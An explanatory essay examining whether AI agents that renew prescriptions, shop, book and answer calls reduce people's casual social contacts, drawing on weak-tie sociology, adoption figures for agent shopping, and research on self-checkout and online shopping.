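# How AI agents that handle everyday transactions could weaken casual social ties

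## Weak ties, casual contacts and the argument about AI agents

Weak ties are acquaintances, people someone knows and sometimes talks to but is not close to. Sociologists have studied what these ties do since the early 1970s, and psychologists have more recently asked whether even briefer exchanges, such as those with a barista, affect how people feel. A newer worry connects this research to AI agents, software that carries out a task for a person over several steps, such as choosing, booking or paying. Many everyday tasks bring people into contact with others incidentally. If software takes over these tasks, people may lose that contact and whatever good it did.

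### One errand, done two ways

Suppose a patient's blood-pressure tablets are running out. She rings the clinic and speaks to a receptionist, then sees the doctor, who renews the prescription. At the pharmacy she waits in line beside a man from her street. An assistant takes the prescription, the pharmacist answers a question about a cough, and a cashier takes the money. She has come into contact with six people, though she set out to see only the doctor.

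In Utah she can now do part of this with software. Since January 2026 the state has let an AI service called Doctronic renew some prescriptions, under a programme that suspends certain rules while a company tests a new technology. The service lets residents skip the doctor's office (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks her medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4.

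Amazon also offers a Health AI that sends prescription renewal requests to a clinician at One Medical, its primary-care company, and lets the patient choose which pharmacy fills them. If she chooses Amazon's own pharmacy, it delivers the tablets to her door. Amazon notes that she can still reach a pharmacist at any hour, but she has to decide to do so, whereas at the counter the pharmacist was already there. If she calls the clinic, she may not speak to a receptionist either. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that Amazon's call-handling software can book an appointment, take a refill request and answer a question about parking in one conversation. It passes callers to staff if they ask for a person, sound frustrated or have an urgent problem.

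Used together, these products can eliminate all six contacts, but they don't have to. Of the 2,317 refill requests that Doctronic received from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600, and the pilot's design has physicians check the early requests for each group of medicines. The patient may never communicate with those physicians, however. Patients who already ordered refills through an ordinary app and received them by post had lost most of these contacts before AI agents arrived.

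Most of the dispute over Doctronic is about medical safety, namely whether the software can see blood tests and who is responsible for a mistake. Nonalgorithmic also remarks that a quick refill is "a visit you did not have", which is closer to the social argument. People will notice if the doctor's visit disappears, because it has an obvious purpose. The loss of contact with the receptionist, the neighbour and the cashier is harder to notice, because nobody goes to a pharmacy to meet them.

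### Strong, weak and absent ties

Discussions of casual contacts usually start from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). It defines the strength of a tie as a combination, probably linear, of the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, its intimacy (which Granovetter explains as mutual confiding) and the services they do each other. These four tend to rise and fall together, though each can vary somewhat on its own. Granovetter left the question of how to measure and weight them for later, and thought it enough for his purposes if most people could roughly agree whether a given tie was strong, weak or absent.

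Strong ties are relationships that involve a lot of time, intimacy and mutual help, such as those with family or a close friend. Weak ties are acquaintances, as Granovetter describes them in a later review, *The Strength of Weak Ties: A Network Theory Revisited* (1983). They interested him because acquaintances move in circles that a person's close friends do not, and so can pass on news the person would otherwise miss.

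A footnote in Granovetter's 1973 paper is a problem for the argument about AI agents. In it, he uses "absent" for both the lack of any relationship and ties "without substantial significance", such as those between neighbours on the same street who nod to each other, or with the vendor from whom someone customarily buys a morning newspaper. A tie can still count as absent when two people know each other's names, if they hardly interact.

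So the man in the pharmacy queue and the cashier are probably absent ties in Granovetter's sense, rather than weak ties, and his case for the strength of weak ties does not cover them. The same is true of many service encounters, meaning contacts between customers and the people serving them. Writers who cite that case from the 1973 paper to show what society loses when a cashier goes are therefore misapplying it.

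Granovetter concedes in the footnote that in some contexts, such as disasters, it might be useful to distinguish a "negligible" tie from no tie at all. He attributes the ambiguity to his having divided a continuum of tie strength into three categories to simplify the exposition. When he surveyed people who had recently changed jobs, he used frequency of contact as a stand-in for tie strength, with "often" meaning at least twice a week. By that measure alone, a newspaper vendor whom a customer sees every morning would count as a strong tie. The tie is negligible by the rest of his definition, because the two people confide nothing and owe each other nothing beyond the price of the paper.

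### The wider use of "weak tie"

Psychologists who adopted the term have often defined it differently. Pellicano and Heyworth (2025), in *Weak ties and the value of social connections for autistic people*, require only that two people recognise each other and meet repeatedly. Their examples include nodding to a fellow commuter and talking to the shop assistant at the corner store. This is nearly the same pair that Granovetter excluded, and they present his thesis in the next paragraph. Their abstract departs from their own minimum by also counting casual interactions with strangers as weak ties.

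The psychologist Gillian Sandstrom also defines weak ties by mutual recognition. In Vice's *How small talk with almost strangers profoundly affects your happiness*, she describes a weak tie as someone you have seen before and can place, even if you do not know their name. That includes a familiar newspaper vendor but not a cashier on her first day. *Social Interactions and Well-Being* (Sandstrom and Dunn, 2014) defines weak ties more narrowly, as acquaintances. Yet when Michigan Public (2023) described a study in which Sandstrom had people count their daily conversations on two hand-held clickers, it listed strangers first among those to count as weak ties.

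The slippage is easiest to see in service encounters. In a second paper from the same year, *Is Efficiency Overrated?*, Sandstrom and Dunn (2014) ask whether customers might be happier if they treated a service provider as they would an acquaintance. Sandstrom's thesis, *Social interactions and well-being* (2013), says of the same coffee-shop experiment that a genuine exchange means treating the cashier "more like a weak tie than a stranger". Both phrasings imply that the cashier is not already a weak tie. Bennett School's *Weak ties* (2020), written for a general audience, omits this qualification and says that a brief chat with a sales assistant "creates" a weak tie.

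Karen Fingerman, who studies relationships across the life span, has a term that suits these cases better. She calls the people between intimates and complete strangers "consequential strangers". Her chapter *The Consequential Stranger* (2003) opens at a childcare centre at five in the afternoon, when some fifty cars arrive at a car park that usually holds fifteen, and nobody honks. She remarks that the parents are not unusually virtuous, but they have to meet again the next day. In *Consequential Strangers and Peripheral Ties*, Fingerman (2009) writes that most people report a few core ties and hundreds of peripheral ones. She suggests that peripheral ties can supply information and diversion that intimates do not, and can also do some of what intimates do, such as helping when a relative falls ill or making a place feel familiar.

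The sociologists Blokland and Nast (2014) argue in *From Public Familiarity to Comfort Zone* that the absent ties Granovetter set aside help to explain why people feel they belong somewhere. They base this on research in Berlin's mixed neighbourhoods.

Applied to the prescription errand, the two usages come out as follows.

| Contact | Granovetter's 1973 definition | Broad psychological use |
|---|---|---|
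| Doctor the patient has seen for years | Weak tie | Weak tie |
| Pharmacist who knows her name | Absent tie, unless they really talk | Weak tie |
| Receptionist she recognises | Absent tie | Weak tie |
| Neighbour she nods to in the queue | Absent tie | Weak tie |
| Cashier she has never seen before | No relationship | Stranger, though some accounts count the exchange |

It is clearest to keep "weak tie" for acquaintances, as Granovetter did, and to use "casual contact" for any brief exchange with an acquaintance or a stranger. Any value in a brief exchange, such as a nod or buying a newspaper, then has to be shown separately from the evidence about acquaintances.

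There is still one good reason to consider casual contacts and weak ties together, which is that some contacts become ties. A pharmacist who is a stranger in January may be an acquaintance by June, and because tie strength is a continuum, no particular visit marks the change. An agent that takes over the visits removes meetings that would have led to some weak ties. This version of the worry concerns ties that never form, which are much harder to count than ties that lapse.

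### Agents, assistants, trust and social capital

An AI assistant is a chatbot that answers and advises but leaves the action to the person, while an agent acts on the person's behalf. Product names don't always follow this distinction. Amazon calls its Health AI both an "agentic AI health assistant" and an agent on the same page. The same software can act as an assistant when it explains a cholesterol result and as an agent when it sends off a renewal request. Handing over the whole task is called delegation, and it removes the need to queue at the pharmacy. An assistant can also reduce social contact, for example when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of asking an aunt.

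The wider version of the argument also relies on the ideas of generalised trust and social capital. Generalised trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. It differs from trust in a particular person, which Granovetter discussed in 1973 when he proposed that people trust a leader if someone they know can vouch for that leader. Social capital means the networks, norms and trust that help people act together, for example to run a school fair or oppose a road scheme. A community can therefore be short of social capital even if its members have many close friends.

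### The argument in four claims

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper that breaks opinions about AI into chains of reasoning, records one speaker's argument that machines replace workers in shops and restaurants because they serve customers more conveniently. The speaker concludes that human experience becomes poorer, because people lose their everyday interactions with those workers, which are a fundamental part of life. In *Let Me Google that For You*, Littlejohn argues that people talk less at the water-cooler or on the sideline of a football match because they can look everything up, and that AI agents will remove the remaining occasions to ask someone a favour.

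The speaker's chain moves quickly at two points. It passes over the possibility that people find their company somewhere else, and it assumes the value of the interactions by calling them fundamental. Spelled out, the argument needs four claims:

1. AI agents remove casual contacts that people would otherwise have had.
2. Other human contact does not take their place.
3. The lost contacts did something valuable.
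4. The loss is large enough to matter, for individuals or for communities.

A rough formula shows how the claims depend on one another. The weekly loss is *n* × (1 − *r*) × *v*, where *n* is the number of contacts an agent removes from someone's week, *r* is the share replaced by other contacts of similar worth, and *v* is the average value of one contact. If an agent removes four contacts and the person replaces two of them, two are lost, and whether that matters depends on *v*. If *r* is 1 or *v* is zero, there is no loss, whatever *n* is. If *r* is above 1, the person ends up with more human contact than before. The formula is too simple because *v* is unlikely to be constant. The only conversation of the day may matter far more than the tenth, and an acquaintance who mentions a job may be worth far more than one who mentions the weather.

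To tell whether agents remove contacts, researchers need to know what people would have done without an agent. Usage figures alone would overstate the number of contacts lost, since some delegated errands would otherwise have been done on a website. Better evidence would come from diaries that people keep before and after they start delegating, or from clinics' and shops' own counts of calls and visits. Asking people to list their contacts is a poor substitute. In *Why less may be more*, a study of people living with long-term illness, participants placed the people who supported them on a diagram of three circles, but left out many weak ties they later mentioned in interviews, including friends at the local shop.

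There are two hypotheses about whether other contact fills the gap. Under displacement, people lose human contact because a technology serves the same purpose or takes up the time. Under time reallocation, they spend the time it saves with other people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) argues that displacement can happen even if nobody wants a machine for company, because an assistant is always available and using it spares people the awkwardness of asking for help. To settle the question, researchers would have to track each person's contact over the whole week and, ideally, randomly assign who uses the AI. They would also have to record who the contact was with, because an extra hour with a spouse may be welcome without replacing an acquaintance.

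The confusion over terms affects the claim about value most. Testing that claim also requires experiments, because a simple correlation cannot show whether chatting makes people cheerful or cheerful people chat more. Sandstrom and Dunn's coffee-shop study avoids this problem by assigning some customers to talk to the cashier and others to be quick, but both groups still met a cashier, whereas an agent removes the visit itself. Each supposed benefit needs its own test, since a chat that improves someone's mood may teach them nothing and leave their trust in strangers unchanged. Some contacts have negative value. An encounter with a rude receptionist still counts toward *n*, and a patient without a car may be glad to avoid the trip.

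The size of the effect is the hardest to establish, because it depends on adding up small effects over many contacts, and the total will differ greatly between people. Someone who works in a busy office may never notice that they no longer talk to the pharmacist, while someone retired and living alone may have few other conversations that day. Effects on communities are also hard to measure. An experiment that gives an agent to a few hundred scattered volunteers leaves their neighbours, shops and clubs as they were, so it cannot show what happens when most of a town delegates its errands and the pharmacy cuts its counter staff. To study that, researchers need to compare places that adopted a technology at different times and separate its effect from other changes there.

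## Which human contacts AI agents remove, and how many so far

An agent removes a human contact only if a person would have been at the other end of the task. Someone who buys a lamp from a website speaks to nobody, so an agent that buys it for her saves her some typing and costs her no conversation. Most published figures on AI agents count orders or payments, and so lump that lamp together with errands that did involve a person. A simple rule pulls them apart:

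contacts lost = delegated tasks that would have involved a person − contacts that replace them

This is the *n* × (1 − *r*) of the earlier formula, written out in words.

### An invented week

In this invented example, Anna and Ben each have ten errands in a week: four at staffed counters, two by phone, three that they already do online and one at a self-checkout. Each gives five of the ten to an agent.

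| Kind of task | Tasks in the week | Involves a person? | Anna delegates | Ben delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed counter | 4 | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Phone call | 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Already online | 3 | No | 3 | 0 |
| Self-checkout | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 contacts | 5 tasks, 2 contacts lost | 5 tasks, 5 contacts lost |

Anna and Ben would get the same score on a survey of how much people delegate. But if nobody new replaces the people they no longer deal with, Anna has lost two contacts out of six and Ben has lost five.

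The rule of one contact per task is too simple. The patient renewing her prescription had contact with six people on one errand. People also combine errands into one trip. If she goes into town for stamps, bread and tablets and delegates only the tablets, she loses contact with the people at the pharmacy but still walks down the same street. If she delegates all three, she has no reason to go, so she also misses the neighbours she would have passed. The last errand someone delegates can therefore remove more contact than the first.

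Delegation can also bring new contacts, such as a courier at the door or a returns clerk when the agent has bought the wrong size. Whether people spend the time they save with others is a separate and harder question. A count based on customers' weeks also leaves out the contacts that service workers lose. If a cashier serves 200 customers a day and a quarter of them start sending agents, each of those customers loses one exchange and the cashier loses 50.

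### Buying goods

Shopping used to involve a sales assistant, a cashier or both, but agents buy from online stores, where shoppers already met neither. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026; BFCM stands for Black Friday and Cyber Monday) tracks the orders that agents place with merchants in the company's fraud-prevention network. In the week of 23 November, agents placed 80% of these orders through the stores' ordinary web pages, browsing, filling the basket, typing in the address and paying much as a shopper would. The other 20% used a commerce protocol, a set of technical rules that gives the agent direct access to the store's checkout. A shopper placing either kind of order by hand would have used a web page.

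It is less clear that she would have placed the order online. In *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026), the trade publication PYMNTS reports that 45% of people who use AI to shop have bought from a store that was new to them. Some presumably swapped one website for another. Others may have stopped using a shop in town and so lost a human contact. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), also from PYMNTS, suggests that swapping websites is more common, because 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were still completed on Amazon's own site.

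The size of agents' orders also suggests that they have removed few regular contacts with shop staff so far. People get to know a cashier by buying small things often, like bread or a newspaper. On Forter's network, the average agent order over the peak season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, and over the preceding 90 days only 26% of agent orders were under $50. People seem to be using agents for bigger and less frequent purchases, which seldom helped them get to know shop staff even when they bought in person.

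TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* describes a British trial in which an agent paid for nine pizzas straight from a bank account. Ordering pizza once meant phoning the shop and talking to whoever picked up. For customers who had already moved to an app, the agent replaces only the app. Somebody still has to hand over the pizzas.

Some purchases now have software acting for the seller as well as the buyer. When a shopper uses Google's Gemini assistant to pick a Walmart product, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. This removes no more human contact than shopping on Walmart's website already did.

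### Booking travel, tables and appointments

Travel is one of the largest categories of purchases people have handed to AI agents so far. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that flights, travel and lodging made up more than 40% of what agents spent through Stripe, an online payment processor, in early to mid November. Travel's share of orders is probably smaller, because Forter puts the average agent order at $509 for travel and $249 for physical goods. People used to buy travel from a travel agent or an airline clerk, but for most travellers a website replaced them long ago.

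Many small businesses, such as restaurants and hair salons, still take bookings by phone. If a business has a booking page, the AI agent fills it in and nobody loses a conversation they would otherwise have had. If it only takes calls, the agent has to phone, as Google's Duplex software did in a 2018 demonstration, calling a restaurant and a hair salon in a natural-sounding voice. The customer then loses a short exchange with whoever answers, and that person talks to a machine instead.

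Delegating a booking to an AI agent usually removes only a minute of conversation. The customer still goes to dinner or spends half an hour in the hairdresser's chair. Utah's prescription service, by contrast, can replace the visit itself, though only on a small scale so far.

### Phoning a business, or disputing a bill

A business can also use an AI receptionist, a program that answers its calls, like the Amazon software that Kayser described. This removes the human receptionist even for patients who have never delegated anything to an AI agent and may not own a smartphone.

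Once software replaces one person in a conversation, replacing the other removes no further human contact, so adding the two replacement rates overstates the loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers' agents place 20% of calls to businesses, AI receptionists answer 30%, and the two are unrelated. People would then be at both ends of 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of calls, so 44% of the conversations would be lost, not 50%. The difference is the 6% of calls with software at both ends. Researchers have begun to study such exchanges in their own right because, as *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, agents increasingly interact with one another.

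The figures for shopping agents don't cover phone calls. Forter counts orders and Stripe counts payments, so neither includes a call to ask whether the hardware shop has grey paint, whether a person or an AI makes or answers it. A clinic's call log, split by whether staff or software answered, would be a better source. AI receptionists may remove contacts faster than shopping agents do, because customers adopt shopping agents one at a time, while a clinic that switches its phone line to AI changes the call for every patient on the same day.

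A customer who disputes a bill with a phone company or an airline talks to a call-centre worker they will almost certainly never speak to again, and is often annoyed before the call begins. Few people would miss this contact, and the wait on hold gives them a good reason to delegate it. But a customer who disputes a bill with a plumber or a dentist's bookkeeper may well see that person again, and the conversation may be how the two sides stay on good terms. An agent that sends a firm letter could get the money back but damage the relationship.

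### Asking for a recommendation

In the tasks so far, the person at the other end is nearly always someone doing a job, and usually an absent tie in Granovetter's sense. Recommendations are different because people ask colleagues, cousins and the neighbour with the same boiler for them, as well as shop staff. AI could replace some of these conversations with actual acquaintances, even if it is only an assistant and not an agent.

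People already use AI heavily for product research. PYMNTS's *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026) estimates that nearly 50 million American adults begin their product research with AI. A month later, PYMNTS put the number at about 61 million. Of the people who used AI for retail research, 83% changed at least one decision because of it, such as the brand, the price or the shop.

It is unclear whether these people would otherwise have asked a person, since many had been using a search box. PYMNTS describes a group of consumers who now use AI for research they once did on Amazon, and more than half of them still buy there. For that group, the chatbot has replaced product listings and strangers' reviews rather than conversations. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a more worrying claim, that shoppers trust chatbots more than their best friends.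 Even if that is true, trust is weak evidence of whom people ask. Someone who thinks a chatbot knows more about vacuum cleaners may still ask a friend, partly as an excuse to talk.

The same substitution can happen inside a staffed shop. In August, Home Depot extended its AI shopping assistant, Magic Apron, to all its stores after a limited trial, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). A customer who asks the assistant which screws hold plasterboard still visits the store and may still pay a cashier, but doesn't ask the employee in the aisle, and order counts don't include that lost contact.

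### How much people had delegated by late 2026

Figures on AI shopping fall into three kinds, which differ enormously in size. Some count people who use AI at any point while shopping, and others count store visits referred by an AI assistant. The smallest count orders that an agent placed itself, and only these measure how much shopping people delegate to agents.

Wahba reports that 54% of adults have tried AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. The gap seems reasonable given how agents performed in a test by Visa. The company told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 shopping trips. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents failed to ask questions a decent sales assistant would ask, such as whether the television had to work with video games.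 Visa is building payment tools for agents, so it had no obvious motive to make them look bad.

AI assistants send few visitors to retail sites, but the number is rising fast. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) cites early Adobe figures showing AI referrals to retail sites up more than 150% from last year. The consultancy Bain, using data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, found in November that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. People who click through from a chatbot still do their own shopping on a website.

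Agents themselves placed about one in 6,150 orders, or 0.016%, according to Manic (2026) in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. Payment data allow a rough check. Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, against $40 billion in total payments over the same days of 2025, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. That is one dollar in 2,000, or about one in 2,400 if Stripe's total grew by 19%, as the volume on Forter's network did. Agent orders on Forter's network are 2.2 times as large as direct ones, so one dollar in 2,400 would mean roughly one order in 5,300. This estimate is imprecise because it applies ratios from Forter's merchants to Stripe's, but it is close to Manic's.

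At a rate of one in 6,150 orders, a person who places five online orders a week would use an agent for one about every 24 years. In practice, a small number of enthusiasts account for these orders, and they may have delegated much of their weekly shopping.

The true share could be somewhat higher, because merchants may mistake some agents that fill in a store's own forms for human shoppers. The share would probably also rise if more stores allowed agents. QVC lets them complete purchases, but Amazon, the most popular destination for AI-assisted shopping, blocks outside agents while it builds its own.

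The best reason to take the small numbers seriously is how fast they are growing. Over the Black Friday week, agent orders on Forter's network were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Meta's agent Muse, released only in September, accounted for 53% of agent orders in the week to 29 November. Agents' spending through Stripe reached 115 times its 1 September level, and 41% of the people who used an agent over the long weekend were first-time users, as FinWave Japan reports. Stripe's head of economic research told the *New York Times* that this was "a three-month-old technology" and that users seemed to be coming back.

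Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing and design firm Accenture Song, says that agents made less than 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday and could make 10% next year, according to Lichtenberg. Starting from one order in 6,150, reaching 10% would take a rise of about 600-fold, roughly three times the growth Forter saw in the past year, and from a much larger base. That isn't impossible, but Oteh's firm advises retailers on shopping by AI agents. Even if agents did reach 10%, they would have almost no effect on human contact if they only took over purchases that people already made on websites.

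### Which contacts go first

Routine calls to businesses look the most likely to be replaced by AI agents. They are short and predictable, they involve no handover of goods, and businesses can automate them without waiting for customers to adopt anything. Requests for advice from shop staff or acquaintances are probably next, because people can take advice from AI without trusting it with their money. More than half of adults have already used AI somewhere in their shopping, but it is unknown how many questions they have stopped asking each other.

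For now, agents are less likely to remove human contact at staffed counters. They buy online, so anyone who delegates a counter purchase has to have it delivered, and for a loaf or a coffee, delivery costs more than most people would pay to avoid the walk. Pharmacies are an exception, because a month's tablets are light, needed regularly and easy to post.

People already buy flights, hotel rooms, televisions and most of what agents bought on Black Friday with little human contact, so agents can remove little more. Haircuts, restaurant meals and dental check-ups involve plenty of contact, and the customer still has to turn up even if an agent makes the booking.

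## What self-checkout and online shopping did to everyday contact

Shops were taking people out of everyday purchases long before AI agents arrived. According to The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, the American supermarket chain Kroger installed the first self-checkout machines in its Atlanta stores in 1986, and many more shops adopted them during the Covid-19 pandemic. *The Impact of Online Shopping on Retail Building Space and Energy Demand* (2025) reports that online orders made up 16% of American retail sales by 2024. Self-checkout and online shopping are the nearest precedents for AI agents because both let customers finish an errand while dealing with fewer people, and the public has used them for years.

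### What each technology removes

At a staffed till, a shopper deals with the cashier for as long as the scanning and paying take. At a self-checkout, she does that work herself and loses the exchange with the cashier. The rest of the trip is unchanged. She still passes people on the street, asks someone in the aisle where the eggs are and waits near other customers. An attendant usually watches over the machines and helps if a barcode won't scan or she is buying wine, but that contact tends to start with a problem. The Shift Project studies self-checkout together with understaffing and customers' rudeness to staff, and an attendant minding a whole row of machines has little time to chat.

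Online ordering removes the shopping trip, and with it the chance to meet people on the street, in the aisles and in the queue. The only contact left is with a courier at the door or, if the shopper collects the order, whoever hands over the bags. Few people have stopped going to food stores entirely. The Feedback Group, a research firm, surveyed 1,230 Americans who buy groceries online and found that 90% also shop in a physical food store (The Shelby Report, 2025).

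Shops can lose sales without losing many visits, and contact depends on the visits. Chicago Booth Review's *How Stores Could Survive the ‘Retail Apocalypse’* reports an estimate by an economist named Tran that the spread of broadband cut households' spending in physical stores by roughly 11% between 2004 and 2019. The number of shopping trips fell only modestly. People seem mostly to have kept going to the shops but bought less there.

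Some may even have gone out more. Chicago Booth Review's *Grocery Deliveries Help People Go Out and Shop More* reports this from a study that followed thousands of American families from 2016 to 2019. This is a kind of time reallocation, but a family that drives to a shopping centre instead of the supermarket may have replaced a cashier it recognised with several it doesn't. Both studies end before the pandemic, when home delivery jumped.

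### Why customers choose the machine

People usually say they use self-checkout for its speed, which is partly an illusion. Becca Taylor, an economist at the University of Illinois, and her colleagues found that transactions with a cashier were on average 100 seconds shorter. Taylor suggests that time seems to pass faster for customers who are busy scanning. Self-checkout can still get someone out of the shop sooner if it has no queue. Other customers like the control they get from scanning and bagging their own things. *Digital Transformation of Grocery In-Store Shopping*, a review of research on shop technology, notes this autonomy and lists efficiency and consistency among the features that persuade people to use self-checkout.

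Privacy is the reason with the best evidence. A cashier sees everything a customer buys, and Taylor's team studied whether that affects what people buy and where they pay. University of Illinois' *Consumers prefer self-checkout when buying stigmatized products, study shows* describes their analysis of scanner records from a grocery chain around Washington, D.C., from 2008 to 2011, when the chain was first installing self-checkout machines. Across all afternoon transactions at 51 stores, customers took 19% of items through self-checkout, but 42% of condoms and 43% of pregnancy tests. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for basket size and for fresh produce, which is a nuisance to weigh and code.

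They also compared sales before and after the machines arrived, in a sample of transactions from 30 stores. Sales of condoms, bowel treatments and yeast-infection products rose, while sales of period products did not, perhaps because people buy those regardless of who is watching. This second result is weaker, and the paper's abstract, reproduced in The Dangerous Economist's *Does automation reduce stigma?* (2025), calls the sales effects "positive but noisy". It also estimates that customers would accept extra time worth 8.5 cents for the privacy, which is about 20 seconds for someone who values her time at $15 an hour.

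A natural experiment elsewhere found a clearer rise in sales. Two shops in a grocery chain installed self-service tills, and *What Do You Buy When No One's Watching?* compares the gap between their sales of stigmatised and mundane items with the same gap in shops without the tills. Sales of the stigmatised items rose by 10 to 15%. Candy accounted for part of the rise, so some customers may have been avoiding judgement of their diet.

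For purchases like these, customers are better off without the exchange with the cashier. Being recognised presumably makes it worse, so the cashiers who know a customer, and are most likely to make her day, are also the ones she least wants scanning her pregnancy test.

### When customers want a person

In the Illinois records, the same customers preferred staffed tills for fresh produce, flowers and bulky bags of dog food. Taylor concludes that shoppers gain from having both kinds of till and would be worse off if a shop switched entirely to machines.

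*Feeling rewarded and entitled to be served* (Nusrat and Huang, 2024) examined how using self-checkout instead of a cashier affects customers' loyalty to a shop. It reported five studies of people recruited online, according to Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* In the first, a survey of people who had bought groceries in the past week, those who had used a cashier reported more loyalty. In the next three, participants imagined a supermarket trip on which either a cashier scanned and bagged everything or they did it themselves. The two groups felt about equally loyal when buying six items, but with 18 items the cashier's customers felt significantly more loyal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports.

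Customers seem to have missed the service more than the company. The effort that a cashier saves and customers' sense that they are entitled to be served explained the gap in loyalty. In the fifth study, the researchers randomly assigned people who were about to go grocery shopping to read a short passage, either about trees or about how rewarding it can be to finish an effortful task yourself. The participants then shopped, uploaded their receipts and said which till they had used. Self-checkout customers who had read about effort were about as loyal as customers who used a cashier. Reading about effort probably would not have had this effect if customers had mainly missed the human contact. However, Nusrat and Huang measured loyalty and did not ask whether anyone felt lonely.

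A much larger survey, covering many services, found that the preference for dealing with a person varied a lot with the task. The polling company Opinium questioned a representative sample of 10,000 UK adults in late 2024 for the Belonging Forum, which campaigns against isolation. Of those surveyed, 48% said they would be more likely to return to a shop where a person served them, and 9% said less likely (Belonging Forum, 2025). For a shop where they could ask staff questions, the figures were 60% and 8%.

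| Task | What more people preferred | Share preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering in a restaurant | A person | 65% |
| Getting a car's annual roadworthiness test | A person | 56% |
| Making an insurance claim | A person | 49% |
| Main supermarket shop | A person | 41% (30% preferred self-service) |
| A few items at the supermarket | A machine | 40% |
| Buying train tickets | A machine | 39% |
| Basic banking | A machine | 53% |

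The split between the main shop and a few items matches what Nusrat and Huang found about basket size. People want help when there is work to do or something could go wrong. If they feel the same way about AI agents, they will readily let them buy train tickets but hesitate to let them handle insurance claims. However, someone who tells a pollster that she prefers a cashier may still go to whichever till is free.

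Opinium also asked about staff who chat about things other than shopping, the kind of contact that campaigners against self-checkout want to protect. This appealed to 44% of respondents, while 14% said it would make them less likely to come back. Some of that 14% are probably shy, anxious or tired and find a machine a relief, though the survey doesn't give their reasons. Other people who find shops difficult still prefer to be served by a person. People with disabilities were among the keenest on human service, along with people over 55, especially older women. Dean (2008), in *Shopper age and the use of self‐service technologies*, similarly found that when self-checkout was newer, older consumers had less confidence with the machines, missed human interaction more and used self-checkout less often.

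### Does self-checkout make people lonelier?

Journalists and academics often suggest that self-checkout weakens casual social ties. RetailWire's *Self-Checkout Could Be Making Americans Lonelier* (2023) argues that customers who stop seeing cashiers lose weak ties, which matter for social life. University of Michigan's *Which lane do you choose at the grocery store?*, an excerpt from an article on the website Upworthy, describes the exchange with a cashier as "one of the last reliably recurring weak-tie interactions" in many people's lives.

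Neither piece cites a measurement of self-checkout's effect on loneliness, and there seems to be no published study that isolates it. The claim is an inference that because brief exchanges do people good and self-checkout removes some of them, its users must be lonelier. Both premises could be true and the conclusion still wrong. The people who would miss the cashier most may still queue for one, and there are hints of this in the surveys of older customers. Others may get all the company they need elsewhere.

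Research on lonely shoppers gives the inference some support. According to *Consumer loneliness*, a systematic review, lonely people go to shops and talk to sales staff partly to meet a need for social support. Rippé, Smith and Dubinsky (2018), in *Lonely consumers and their friend the retail salesperson*, argue that physical stores could compete with online ones by employing salespeople who satisfy that need. This research suggests that lonely people would suffer if staffed tills disappeared altogether, though it doesn't show that losing cashiers makes anyone lonely.

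Some evidence, however, links general internet use to less loneliness, at least among older people. *Internet use, social isolation, and loneliness among older adults* follows 13,704 people aged 65 and over in the UK, and those who seldom or never went online were lonelier than those who went online every day. Internet use here includes video calls with grandchildren as well as grocery orders, and lonely people may have less reason to go online, so the result is weak evidence about online shopping.

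The Washington chain installed its machines in different stores at different times, which let Taylor's team compare purchases before and after. Researchers could test the claim properly by surveying regular customers of such a chain before and after installation, asking how lonely they felt and how many people they had spoken to that day. The survey would need to include plenty of people who live alone, since an average over all shoppers could hide a large effect on a few. Some shops are now removing machines, so researchers could also survey customers before and after a removal.

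### More hours at home and alone

Americans spend more time at home and alone than they used to. The main evidence is the American Time Use Survey, which asks people everything they did on one day, where they were and who was with them. Sharkey (2024), in *Homebound*, found that adults spent 99 minutes a day more at home in 2022 than in 2003, a rise of about 10%. More than half an hour of that came before the pandemic. Brian Taylor, Morris and Speroni, in *America is becoming a nation of homebodies*, used the same survey and also found that the trend began before Covid-19 and continued after it. Time alone rose from 5.8 hours a day in 2010 to nearly seven in 2024, according to Sherwood News' *Americans are spending more time at home and alone*.

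Brian Taylor's team estimates that daily time on activities outside the home has fallen by about 51 minutes since 2019. ConsumerAffairs (2024) reports that the team sees technology as a big reason, because people got used to shopping and working online during the pandemic.

Sharkey's breakdown suggests a smaller role for shopping in the rise in time spent at home. He separates changes in how much time people spend on each activity from changes in how much of it they do at home. About 71% of the rise came from work, education, eating and drinking, leisure without a computer, exercise, and religion moving into the home, but not shopping. Americans did spend less time shopping in 2022 than in 2003, but Sharkey attributes only a small part of the rise to changes in how people divide their time, which also include less travel and more sleep.

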